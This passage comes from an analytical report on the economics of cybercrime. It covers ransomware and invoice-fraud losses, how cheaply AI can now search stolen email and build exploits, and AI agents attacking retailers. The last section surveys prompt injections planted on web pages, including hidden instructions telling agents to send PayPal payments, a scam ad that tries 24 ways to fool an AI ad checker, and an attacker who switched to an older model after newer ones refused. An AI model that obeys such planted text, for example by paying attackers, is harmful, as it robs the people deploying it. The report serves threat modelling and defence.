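| Q3 2026 | about 20% | $1,025,000 | about $205,000 |

*Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) is the source for the payment rates up to the second quarter of 2026, and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) is the source for the latest figures. A few very large payments largely determine the averages. The median payment rose from $150,000 in the second quarter to $400,000 in the third.

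Ransomware against organizations came to meet Herley's profit condition because average takings rose by several orders of magnitude. Costs rose too, but they are small beside the income. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how small crews who did everything themselves gave way to businesses that buy access, data storage and even call-centre staff to harass victims. The Record reported that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to the brokers who sell access, less than 2 percent of what ransomware victims paid in 2025.

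Chainalysis put ransomware payments in 2025 at $820 million, down 8 percent from $892 million in 2024, even though the number of claimed attacks rose by half (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). Later revisions may erase that decline. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as it identified more payments, and a similar revision would lift the 2025 total to about $900 million. Attacks have continued to increase in 2026, and Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

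Most ransomware gangs do less hunting than the common industry term "big game hunting" implies. Chainalysis, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, calls them "highly opportunistic" because they exploit exposed services and new flaws as these turn up. Coveware estimates that until recently 99 percent of the market chose victims this way. It found in 2025 that Akira, which attacks many companies of all sizes, was paid by a higher share of its victims than gangs that focused on large enterprises.

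The clearest example of real targeting is the Silent Ransom Group, which steals confidential files from law firms and threatens to publish them. In October 2026, Coveware warned senior partners that such groups use the profile pages on their firms' websites to prepare a deception for a particular partner. These pages list each partner's practice, email address and direct phone number. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (Coveware, 2026) describes impostors who walked into law offices posing as IT staff and copied files from the machines. These attacks cost far more than an email, but attackers can learn from a law firm's website who is worth the effort, and the firm's clients expect secrecy. Payments to the Silent Ransom Group were a main reason for the jump in the average payment in the second quarter of 2026.

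Mass extortion has become less effective. The gang CL0P buys a zero-day exploit for a program that many companies use to store or transfer files, copies data from as many of them as it can, and then extorts each one. A payload against a popular AI agent would scale in the same way, by exploiting a weakness that many targets share. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25 percent of more than 100 victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, and about 2.5 percent of 2,000 to 3,000 victims paid in the MOVEit campaign of 2023. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign and very few in 2025, even though the data stolen in 2025 was sensitive. The cost per victim hardly changed, but the gain fell as companies learned that paying does not release them from their duty to notify regulators and that thieves often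 keep the data anyway.

### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account and persuades someone to send money to the wrong account. In a common version, the criminal poses as a supplier and sends new bank details. The hidden paragraph in the roofing-tile PDF is the same kind of fraud, aimed at the building firm's agent instead of a bookkeeper.

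The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, second only to investment fraud. Those losses rose 10 percent from 2024 and averaged about $123,000 per complaint. Phishing and spoofing, which are mostly mass attacks, drew nearly eight times as many complaints but only $216 million in losses, or about $1,100 each. The real gap is smaller because some phishing victims lose money through a later fraud that the FBI files under another heading, but such cases would have to be very common to account for a hundredfold difference.

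Business email compromise uses modest technology. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) summarises cases handled by the security consultancy S-RM, in which 80 percent of business email compromises came from phishing for login details. Many victims had set up multi-factor authentication badly, and where it did work, attackers often stole the token that keeps a user logged in. Attackers therefore get into many of these inboxes with a scalable attack, and can then read the correspondence, find out which invoices are due and write one convincing message. Reading the correspondence takes time, but it also helps them judge whether the victim is worth robbing.

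### Getting the money out

According to CyberScoop's report on the FBI's figures, most business email compromise involves bank transfers, so the thief has to move the money before a bank freezes it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent. That rate applies only to cases that reached the FBI's recovery team, and the frozen money equals about 3 percent of all losses reported to IC3 that year.

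Suppose a criminal spends $2,000 (an invented figure) on each attempt at business email compromise, and each success diverts $123,000. Without freezes, one success in 61 attempts would cover the cost. If banks froze 58 percent of the money, the criminal would need one success in about 26. Fast reporting by victims, which helps banks freeze the money, therefore makes the crime less profitable even when it doesn't prevent the initial deception.

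Thieves who rely on money mules also risk having a mule's account frozen, as a case from the FBI shows. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to what was supposed to be a title company. The account belonged to an unwitting mule, whom fraudsters had tricked with an overpayment scam and then told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The bank froze the account. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and because of the earlier freeze the banks caught and recalled the transfer.

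Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that when a bank reverses a transfer after the mule has sent the money on, the mule bears the loss. Some account-takeover thieves now split the proceeds into 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once, according to the FBI, which makes the money harder to chase but requires many more accounts.

Cryptocurrency removes most of this difficulty, because no bank can reverse a payment. Ransomware victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and it was involved in $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 in 2025. A deployer whose agent can send cryptocurrency gives up a protection that ordinary bank transfers provide.

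### How far to trust the loss figures

Many estimates of cybercrime losses come from surveys, and Florêncio and Herley show in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that such estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each answer then stands for 200,000 people, so one unverified claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. Larger samples help less than expected because a few people suffer most of the losses, and a survey may include too many of them or none.

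*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by Ross Anderson and colleagues, avoids relying on such surveys by estimating each type of crime separately from the best available records. It estimates that traditional frauds that have moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost each citizen in the low hundreds of dollars per year. Payment fraud costs tens of dollars, purely computer-based crimes cost tens of cents, and defences cost tens of dollars. The paper concludes that societies should spend less on anticipating cybercrime and more on catching the criminals. Its estimates predate most of the growth in ransomware, although $820 million in ransoms still comes to less than a dollar for each person in the world's rich countries. The burden is much larger for the companies that pay, and the low average doesn't measure their losses from interrupted business.

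Published payment rates for ransomware also disagree widely. For 2024, Chainalysis put the share of victims who paid at 63.8 percent, S-RM at 14 percent, and Coveware at between 25 and 36 percent depending on the quarter. For 2025, Chainalysis reported a fall to 28.8 percent and S-RM a rise to 24 percent. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives 48 percent, but only for organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports that GuidePoint Security's rate fell from 50 percent to just under 21 percent in a year, based on 18 cases in the earlier quarter and 29 in the later one. Each company counts a different group of victims, so a trend within one company's figures is more informative than a comparison between companies, provided that company's mix of clients has not changed.

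Official statistics are also incomplete. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025. It explains that this figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs, that some victims report no amount, and that reports made directly to field offices are excluded. In the UK, *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) used freedom of information requests to find that operators of essential services had reported 30 cyber incidents under a legal duty in 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre knew of 89 serious incidents in its 2024 reporting year, though its count covers a wider range of organizations. The paper also cites an estimate that only about 3 percent of incidents become public.

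Most of the detailed figures come from companies that sell protection. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software. In a letter to law-firm partners, Coveware openly admits to using fear as a message and forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the 100 largest US law firms. A security vendor has an obvious reason to make such a forecast, but Coveware also publishes findings and advice that might discourage customers from paying for negotiations. For example, it repeatedly advises them not to pay for the deletion of stolen data. Traceable amounts, such as cryptocurrency payments and frozen transfers, deserve more confidence than estimates of total harm.

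### Whether the model fits organizations

Herley developed much of his argument with consumers in mind, but applying it to organizations changes the numbers in the model more than the model itself. The evidence supports much of the case that organizations are different. They have more money, they advertise what they do, and any one of hundreds of employees may let an attacker in. If an attempt costs $5,000, an attacker will never profit from a $300 ransom. With a ransom of $400,000, the net gain is $395,000, and the attacker breaks even if one target in 80 is viable. Public information about companies lets the attacker skip many of the other 79, so attacks can be profitable even when viable targets are rarer.

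The objection is strongest for large organizations and for those with secrets to protect. Coveware finds that a company's size poorly predicts whether it will suffer extortion but gives some indication of how it will be attacked. Large enterprises face more targeted attacks on employees' identities and logins, while small and medium-sized ones are more often breached through unpatched software and poorly secured remote access. Espionage groups, which the model leaves out, made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, twice the previous year's share. Mandiant could not determine the motive of another 37 percent.

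The building firm is more like the smaller companies in Coveware's caseload than like the law firms. In 2025 the FBI received over 1,400 ransomware complaints from businesses outside critical sectors. About 240 of them, or 17 percent, came from contractors such as electricians and general builders. The United States has roughly 700,000 construction businesses with employees, so about one in 3,000 filed a complaint. Even if the true number of attacks was ten times higher, a typical firm's chance of being attacked in a given year would be about one in 300. Its exposure to invoice fraud is probably greater, since the FBI received nearly seven times as many complaints about business email compromise as about ransomware.

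## How far AI has lowered the cost of attacking a chosen target

In the earlier example, most of the $50 an attacker spent on each firm would have paid for a person's time, and AI can now do much of that work. An attack on a chosen target has five stages: finding a target, researching it, gaining access, searching what is there and cashing out. Against the building firm, the attacker has to find out that the firm pays its bills through an agent, look up its suppliers, get a message to the agent or into the inbox, work out which invoices are due, and move the diverted payment out of the bank's reach.

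The attacker pays for the first three stages on every target, including the many that yield nothing, so their cost makes up the cost of attack C. The attacker pays for the last two only after getting in, and their cost reduces the net gain G. AI has made the first four stages cheaper, but the fifth, cashing out, still depends mostly on banks and on the people who lend thieves their accounts.

### Going broad and deep at once

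Attackers have traditionally had to choose between going deep, by spending heavily on one valuable victim such as a bank, and going broad, by hitting millions of people in the same crude way. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted that language models would let criminals do both. They start from a simple formula for what an attack is worth:

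value = (profit per exploit) × (number of people affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

The cost of developing an exploit depends little on how many people use the software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so criminals concentrate on popular software. They then have too many victims to study any of them, which is why ransomware attackers make the same demand of everyone.

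Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit costs $20,000 to develop and earns $5 per user. The attacker makes $30,000 against a program with 10,000 users and loses $15,000 against one with 1,000. If a model can do the development for $1,000, attacking the smaller program makes $4,000. The smaller program also becomes worth attacking if development still costs $20,000 but a model reads each victim's files and finds something worth $25 on average.

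Models' mistakes matter less to criminals than to most users. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that probe thousands of targets. The best agent in its February 2026 survey of benchmarks scored only 12.5 percent on one test of exploiting published flaws. At $25 an attempt, an attacker with that success rate would still spend an average of only $200 per break-in.

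*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm per success. AI can raise any of the three. The paper's illustrative figures for cybercrime raise the first two but hold harm per success fixed, which leaves out the tailored extortion that worries Carlini and colleagues most.

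### Searching half a million emails

The main experiment by Carlini and colleagues tests the fourth stage, searching the contents of a hacked computer. They used a public archive as a stand-in for those contents. It holds half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first looked for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers. A conventional scanning tool processed the archive for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, but about three in ten of the items it flagged were false positives. A language model found over 600 passwords and was right more than 95 percent of the time. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole archive.

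In the second test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read every email sent or received by one employee at a time and described everyone that employee was writing to. From remarks about groceries, errands and breakfast meetings, it correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer could use such a secret, and a keyword search would be unlikely to find it. No other model tested found the affair reliably, and running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

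The password search cost between 40 and 67 cents for each of the 150 mailboxes. The search for secrets cost about $20 per mailbox if "several thousand" means $3,000. A person who spent half a minute on each of the 3,300 or so emails in a mailbox would need 28 hours, which would cost $200 at the US minimum wage. So even in early 2025, a model could do this reading for about a tenth of what a minimum-wage reader would cost.

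Models also remove some of the protection that victims had when their data was hard to search. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in each language, while the language model's count varied by no more than 6 percent between languages. In a separate test, a model processed 680 recordings of Enron phone calls, about 23 hours in all, for at most $15 and identified three conversations that clearly incriminated the company.

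The archive is more than twenty years old and people now send fewer passwords by email, so the counts are a poor guide to a modern inbox. The costs are more informative. Carlini and colleagues expected them to keep falling, noting that GPT-4o mini was better at spotting the passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much.

### Gaining access through software flaws

In 2025 Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, so they tested one on obscure software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, including three serious ones. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. People had to check the flagged extensions because the model could not build working exploits. The researchers judged that this would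 not be profitable, since even companies with millions of users offered average rewards of only about $500 for the same type of flaw.

That description of what models can do is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had similarly strong abilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot cut off criminals who use it.

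Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser become public before the updates containing them reach users. In a controlled test, the research group Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could work backwards from these fixes to the flaws and build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The victim would have to click only once. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An exploit used against even a thousandth of them would cost half a cent per user.

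### Researching a firm and writing to it

An attacker who wants to reach one particular firm will more often send its staff a message. In mid-2025, Carlini and colleagues cited studies suggesting that models might already match human experts at writing phishing emails, including spear phishing emails, which are written for a particular recipient. In September 2026, Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals were "absolutely" using AI where it works well, and gave better phishing messages and cloned websites as examples.

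Using a model saves the attacker about $3.60 on such a message. Developers charge for models by the token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Pesoli and colleagues quote prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written for Anthropic's inexpensive Haiku 4.5. Suppose the attacker supplies 5,000 tokens of material about the building firm and its timber supplier, and the model writes a 500-token email. The reading costs half a cent and the writing a quarter of a cent, for a total of 0.75 cents. Half an hour of a person's time at the US minimum wage costs $3.63, about 480 times as much.

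A cheap, well-written message still has to reach someone and persuade them. Email phishing made up a shrinking share of Mandiant's cases even after models could write good emails for almost nothing, so writing quality was evidently not the main obstacle for many attackers.

### What criminals paid for AI-run attacks in 2026

The best cost data come from a criminal's own records. Gambit Security, a threat intelligence company, recovered a server that one operator was using to run open-source AI agents against hundreds of online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that between September 10 and 15 the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The agents took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. The operator also had card-stealing code installed on five companies'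 websites.

The model fees the operator calculated for 101 completed scans averaged $25.46 per target and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. Sela estimates total spending on models at $12,000 to $18,000 over about seven weeks.

The $25 in Sela's title is the price of an attempt. If the September attacks cost the same on average, 105 of them came to about $2,700, or $99 for each of the 27 companies compromised. These figures exclude the operator's own work and the cost of turning card numbers into money. The server held 1,951 typed prompts, only a few per target, which would have taken 65 hours at an assumed two minutes each. Sela describes the findings as interim and partly based on the agents' own logs, which can be wrong. Gambit checked many of the claims against the stolen data and against websites where the malicious code was still running, and found them accurate.

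*AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used open-source AI tools to compromise over 100 company websites for about $5,000. The average intrusion took less than 23 hours. NorForge concluded that smaller online shops had become financially viable targets for the first time. Sela's operator also wrote in Chinese and attacked online shops, so the two reports may describe the same person and may well count some of the same victims.

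Another exposed server was found in November. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reports that agents breached three payment processors and stole 737,793 card numbers. The operator had run a scanning agent against 26 payment and affiliate companies over nine days. Faisal's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (2026) puts the model fees at $75.77 for 24 of the 28 scans, or about $3 each. SOCRadar believes, with medium confidence, that a different agent program carried out the thefts, so the full cost was higher.

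These scans used 7.44 billion tokens at a cost of roughly a cent per million. In one of the 2025 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, a million tokens cost $3. The comparison exaggerates the fall in prices, because the models differ and because agents repeatedly reread the same text, which providers often charge much less to process. Even so, the operator could afford to have an agent exchange thousands of messages about each target.

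In Herley's terms these attacks are still non-scalable, unlike spam, since scanning twice as many companies costs about twice as much. Sela found that the agents mostly took a different route into each victim, as a human intruder would. AI has cut the price of this individual attention to a few dollars.

### The break-even example at fifty cents

In the base example, an attack costs $50 per firm and yields a net gain of $2,000 from a viable one, so the attacker breaks even if one firm in 41 is viable. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50 and the gain stays the same, the break-even density becomes 0.50/2,000.50, or one firm in about 4,000. To break even, an attacker who went after all 700,000 or so US construction businesses with employees would need about 17,000 of them to be viable at $50 an attack, but only 175 at $0.50.

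An attacker who can rank targets does even better. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for 100,000 firms, changing only the cost. The attacker's score ranks a viable firm above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time.

| Viable firms in 100,000 | Share of them attacked at $50 | Share attacked at $0.50 | Non-viable firms attacked at $0.50 | Profit at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% | 99.8% | 86,300 | $1,950,000 |
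| 100 | 19% | 95% | 44,400 | $168,000 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 66% | 7,900 | $9,200 |

When only ten firms in 100,000 are viable, the cheaper attack cuts each viable firm's chance of escape from over 98 percent to about one in three. The attacker no longer needs to be good at picking victims, because attacking 7,900 firms that aren't viable costs little. Cheap research may also improve the score, which would expose the viable firms further.

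Fifty cents is a reasonable cost for an email based on some research, but it is too low for the break-ins that criminals paid for in 2026. The break-even density is one in 80 at the $25.46 cost of the retailer attacks, and about one in 630 at the November campaign's cost of roughly $3 per scan. Both densities assume the same $2,000 gain and ignore the operator's time.

### What cheaper messages do not change

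The break-even density depends on the ratio of C to G, so a smaller gain offsets a fall in cost. If better fraud checks cut the net gain in the example from $2,000 to $20, the attacker who pays $0.50 per attempt again needs one firm in 41 to be viable to break even. If the attacker diverts a $500 payment but expects to lose $600 to mules' fees and frozen accounts, the firm is not a viable target, however cheap the message was.

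Cheap personalisation can still lose money when the gain is small, as the pharmacy spam campaign shows. Personalising its messages at one cent each would have cost $3.5 million and might have brought in $12,600. To break even at that price, the spammer would have needed one $100 sale per 10,000 messages, 1,250 times the campaign's actual yield.

Invoice fraud is at the other extreme. Even if banks freeze money at the rate the FBI's recovery team achieved, the average business email compromise leaves the criminal about $52,000, so one success in five million would pay for one-cent messages. Messages were never a large part of this crime's cost, so making them cheaper barely changes the profit on each success. AI makes more difference by doing the reading, the research and the correspondence with victims, because this work used to limit how many firms one criminal could pursue.

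AI has not removed banks' checks on outgoing payments. Carlini and colleagues instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to wire $500 to an address they specified, using the website of a large international bank. It completed the 11 clicks and seven form entries for about $3. But the test conditions were artificial, and they note that the real bank requires a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient. A similar check on new payees would protect the building firm however little the hidden paragraph cost to write.

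Stolen cards are easier to sell than a diverted payment is to launder, but they lose value as banks cancel them. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that SOCRadar had not seen the cards for sale by early December, although the thief had packaged the data in a format that illegal card shops use. About 400,000 of the cards had not expired. At a hypothetical ten cents each, they would bring in $40,000, several hundred times the scanning fees. A steep fall in the price of stolen cards would therefore not be enough to make this kind of theft unprofitable.

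### Why a cheap bug is not yet a cheap attack

Pesoli and colleagues, writing in May 2026, argue that attacks do not become cheaper in step with the discovery of software flaws. They separate four things that people tend to call "bugs": a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw, a flaw that an attacker could exploit under realistic conditions, and a set of exploits that works reliably against a defended target. AI has made suspected flaws very cheap to find, but each later step takes more work and eliminates many of the candidates.

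Pesoli and colleagues' main example is an earlier search for flaws in Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. The search produced 112 reports. Mozilla, the browser's maker, accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as serious. They assume that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours to check each report, which adds between $255 and $2,545 to the cost of each accepted flaw. Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to build exploits and produced two crude ones. Both worked only in a test version of the browser with security features removed, and Firefox's normal protections would have stopped them.

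Pesoli and colleagues also warn against quoting only the cost of a lucky run. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in a run that cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of a thousand runs would find it. Together, the runs cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The average cost per flaw was therefore at most about $833 if "several dozen" means 24, or $417 if it means 48.

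Part of this argument has weakened since May. GLM-5.3 now builds working Firefox exploits for about half of what each crude one cost then. It had the published fixes to guide it, and Pesoli and colleagues point out that a search is much easier once the flaw is known, but criminals can read those fixes too. Checking suspected flaws is also more work for defenders, who have to understand a flaw before they can change their software safely, while a criminal can often just try it on the target.

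The argument is better supported where it claims that attackers choose the cheapest reliable method. ThreatRoundup describes the methods in the November thefts as "nothing exotic". Sanabria argues that opportunistic attackers have little need for unknown flaws because years-old flaws still bring them enough victims. He had seen no rise in the use of unknown flaws by September, but expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job. This offers small companies limited reassurance, since an agent that costs $3 per scan can search for old flaws as persistently as for new ones.

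October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people in the field named it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who had been less worried about open models, treats that month as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Disclosures measure how fast people find flaws, and many come from defenders, so they do not show how much damage criminals have done. But they give attackers more known flaws to try on anyone who is slow to update.

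### What defenders gain from the same models

Defenders have had access to the strongest models first. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Pesoli and colleagues report that the model identified 271 of the flaws Mozilla fixed for a single Firefox release, 180 of them serious. A discovery is also more useful to Mozilla than to an outsider, because Mozilla can ship the fix.

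Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one. Somebody has to confirm each report, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and for much open-source software that person is a volunteer. Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect the shortage to move from finding flaws to fixing them. They propose that companies that depend on such software pay for validated reports with a repair attached, so that volunteers have less raw output to sort through. The building firm remains exposed to attacks like the one Lee tested until it installs its updates.

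Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, offers a theoretical model of this contest. In simplified notation, the chance of a breach is

q = *b*h / (*b*h + (1 − *b*)(1 + D))

Here *b* is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, *h* is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack (1 if the attacker does not use it), and *D* is the strength of the defender's AI after the attacker has adapted to it. If *b* is 10 percent and the defender invests enough to bring *D* to 4, the chance of a breach falls to about 2 percent. If the attacker then uses AI to double *h* and halve *D*, the chance rises to about 7 percent. That is still below the original 10 percent, but the defender has lost much of the benefit.

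Bono's main result is that adding systems to protect need not favour the attacker if what defenders learn from an attack on one system helps them detect attacks on the others. Otherwise, adding systems leaves defenders with too little effort for each one. No single organization sees enough attacks to recognize a whole campaign, so Bono argues that defenders spend too much on private protection and share too little information. The model isn't backed by field data, but the point applies to AI agents. The developer of a popular agent can see hidden instructions arriving in many customers' inboxes at once, while the building firm sees only the roofing-tile brochure it received.

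### How soon criminals get the best models

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones gives a rough idea of how long developers' safeguards can keep a new ability from criminals. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

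The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets a similar result from its own tests, in which models attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says AISI estimated the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and that it has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became available in November, matched a Claude model from June on three new networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

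Open-weight models trail closed models by less in general ability than in cyber ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. A deployer who relied on that figure would underestimate how long cyber abilities take to spread.

These comparisons measure what a model can do, but a criminal also has to pay for the computers that run it. Criminals can also use closed models that don't refuse their requests. The operator in Sela's report directed the retailer campaign with an older Claude model, because newer ones had refused, and used cheap open-weight models for most of the scanning and intrusion. Refusals by the newest models delayed this operator's access to the best abilities but didn't stop the campaign. If the gap between open and closed models stays at six to seven months, a deployer who writes a threat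 model today and keeps it for a year should assume that criminals will be able to run models as capable as today's best closed ones for nearly half of that year.

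## Attacks seen so far on deployed agents

The criminals who paid $25 per company in September used AI agents to attack ordinary targets, as did the criminal in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Attacks on AI agents are much harder to find. Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection works, and web pages that attempt it are easy to collect. But public reports up to early December 2026 appear to contain only one prompt injection theft from a deployed agent for which both the victim and the sum are known.

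### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first searched for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page or looked out of place, and people checked the results.

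Most of the real injections had no criminal purpose. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others asked assistants to add context to a summary, recommend their business over its competitors, or stay away from the site. One injection was meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few were designed to steal data or delete files on a user's computer, but Google judged these crude. It saw no significant use of the stronger data-theft payloads that security researchers had published in 2025.

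Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish page counts, so the increase could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive also leaves out most social media.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the missing counts for a slightly earlier date. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection in 1.2 billion pages that Common Crawl collected in October 2025, and in pages from two services that catalogue internet-connected machines. Reviewers rejected about half of the matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

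| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Override the system's instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than the total because some injections have several purposes. None of the categories covers payments.

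About 70 percent of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in a page's code or the headers that a server sends before the page. Many others were in text that the page conceals, for example by printing it in the background colour. The researchers could confirm that only 236 were visible to a person. The site's own operator had put the hidden text there in nearly four out of five cases. Only 1.4 percent came from visitors' comments and similar posts, which an outsider could use to plant an injection on someone else's site. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection at that time, which suggests a long-standing practice more than a new wave of attacks.

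Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. Smaller models did worst, following it 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text, which strips out the code showing which passages are hidden. Closed models followed it in 5 of 800 trials. The overall rate is low partly because pages with all their code included were too long for some models to process. In six trials, a model pointed out the instruction but still followed it.

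These rates are a poor guide to the risk for an agent with a bank account. The models only had to write summaries, and the most common injection was a command to ignore their instructions and return random numbers. An attacker trying to steal money would disguise the payload more carefully, and a search for stock phrases would probably miss it. The hidden paragraph in the roofing-tile PDF, for example, says only that a supplier has changed banks. The PDF also arrives by email, which no scan of the public web covers.

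### Pages that ask an agent for money

Security companies have found some pages with plainly criminal aims. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Others contained instructions to buy running shoes, donate through the payment company Stripe or subscribe to a paid plan.

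Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. The attacker hid some of the text, encoded some of it, repeated the command in several languages and labelled the methods in the page's code. Trying this many methods on one page takes almost no effort, and only one has to work. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

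Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders rarely see whether a payload worked. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no system would obey it. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection in attacks. Google, however, thought a similar command to delete files was unlikely to succeed. Even in Unit 42's data, the most common aim, at 28.6 percent, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output.

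Forcepoint, which also sells security products, published similar findings in the same week as Google. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page with step-by-step instructions for a PayPal payment and another that used its metadata to steer agents to a Stripe donation link. Unit 42's donation case also used metadata and Stripe, so Forcepoint and Unit 42 may have found some of the same pages. A third payload appeared to test which AI systems were vulnerable. Forcepoint takes the wording reused across several sites as a sign of organized tools, but neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

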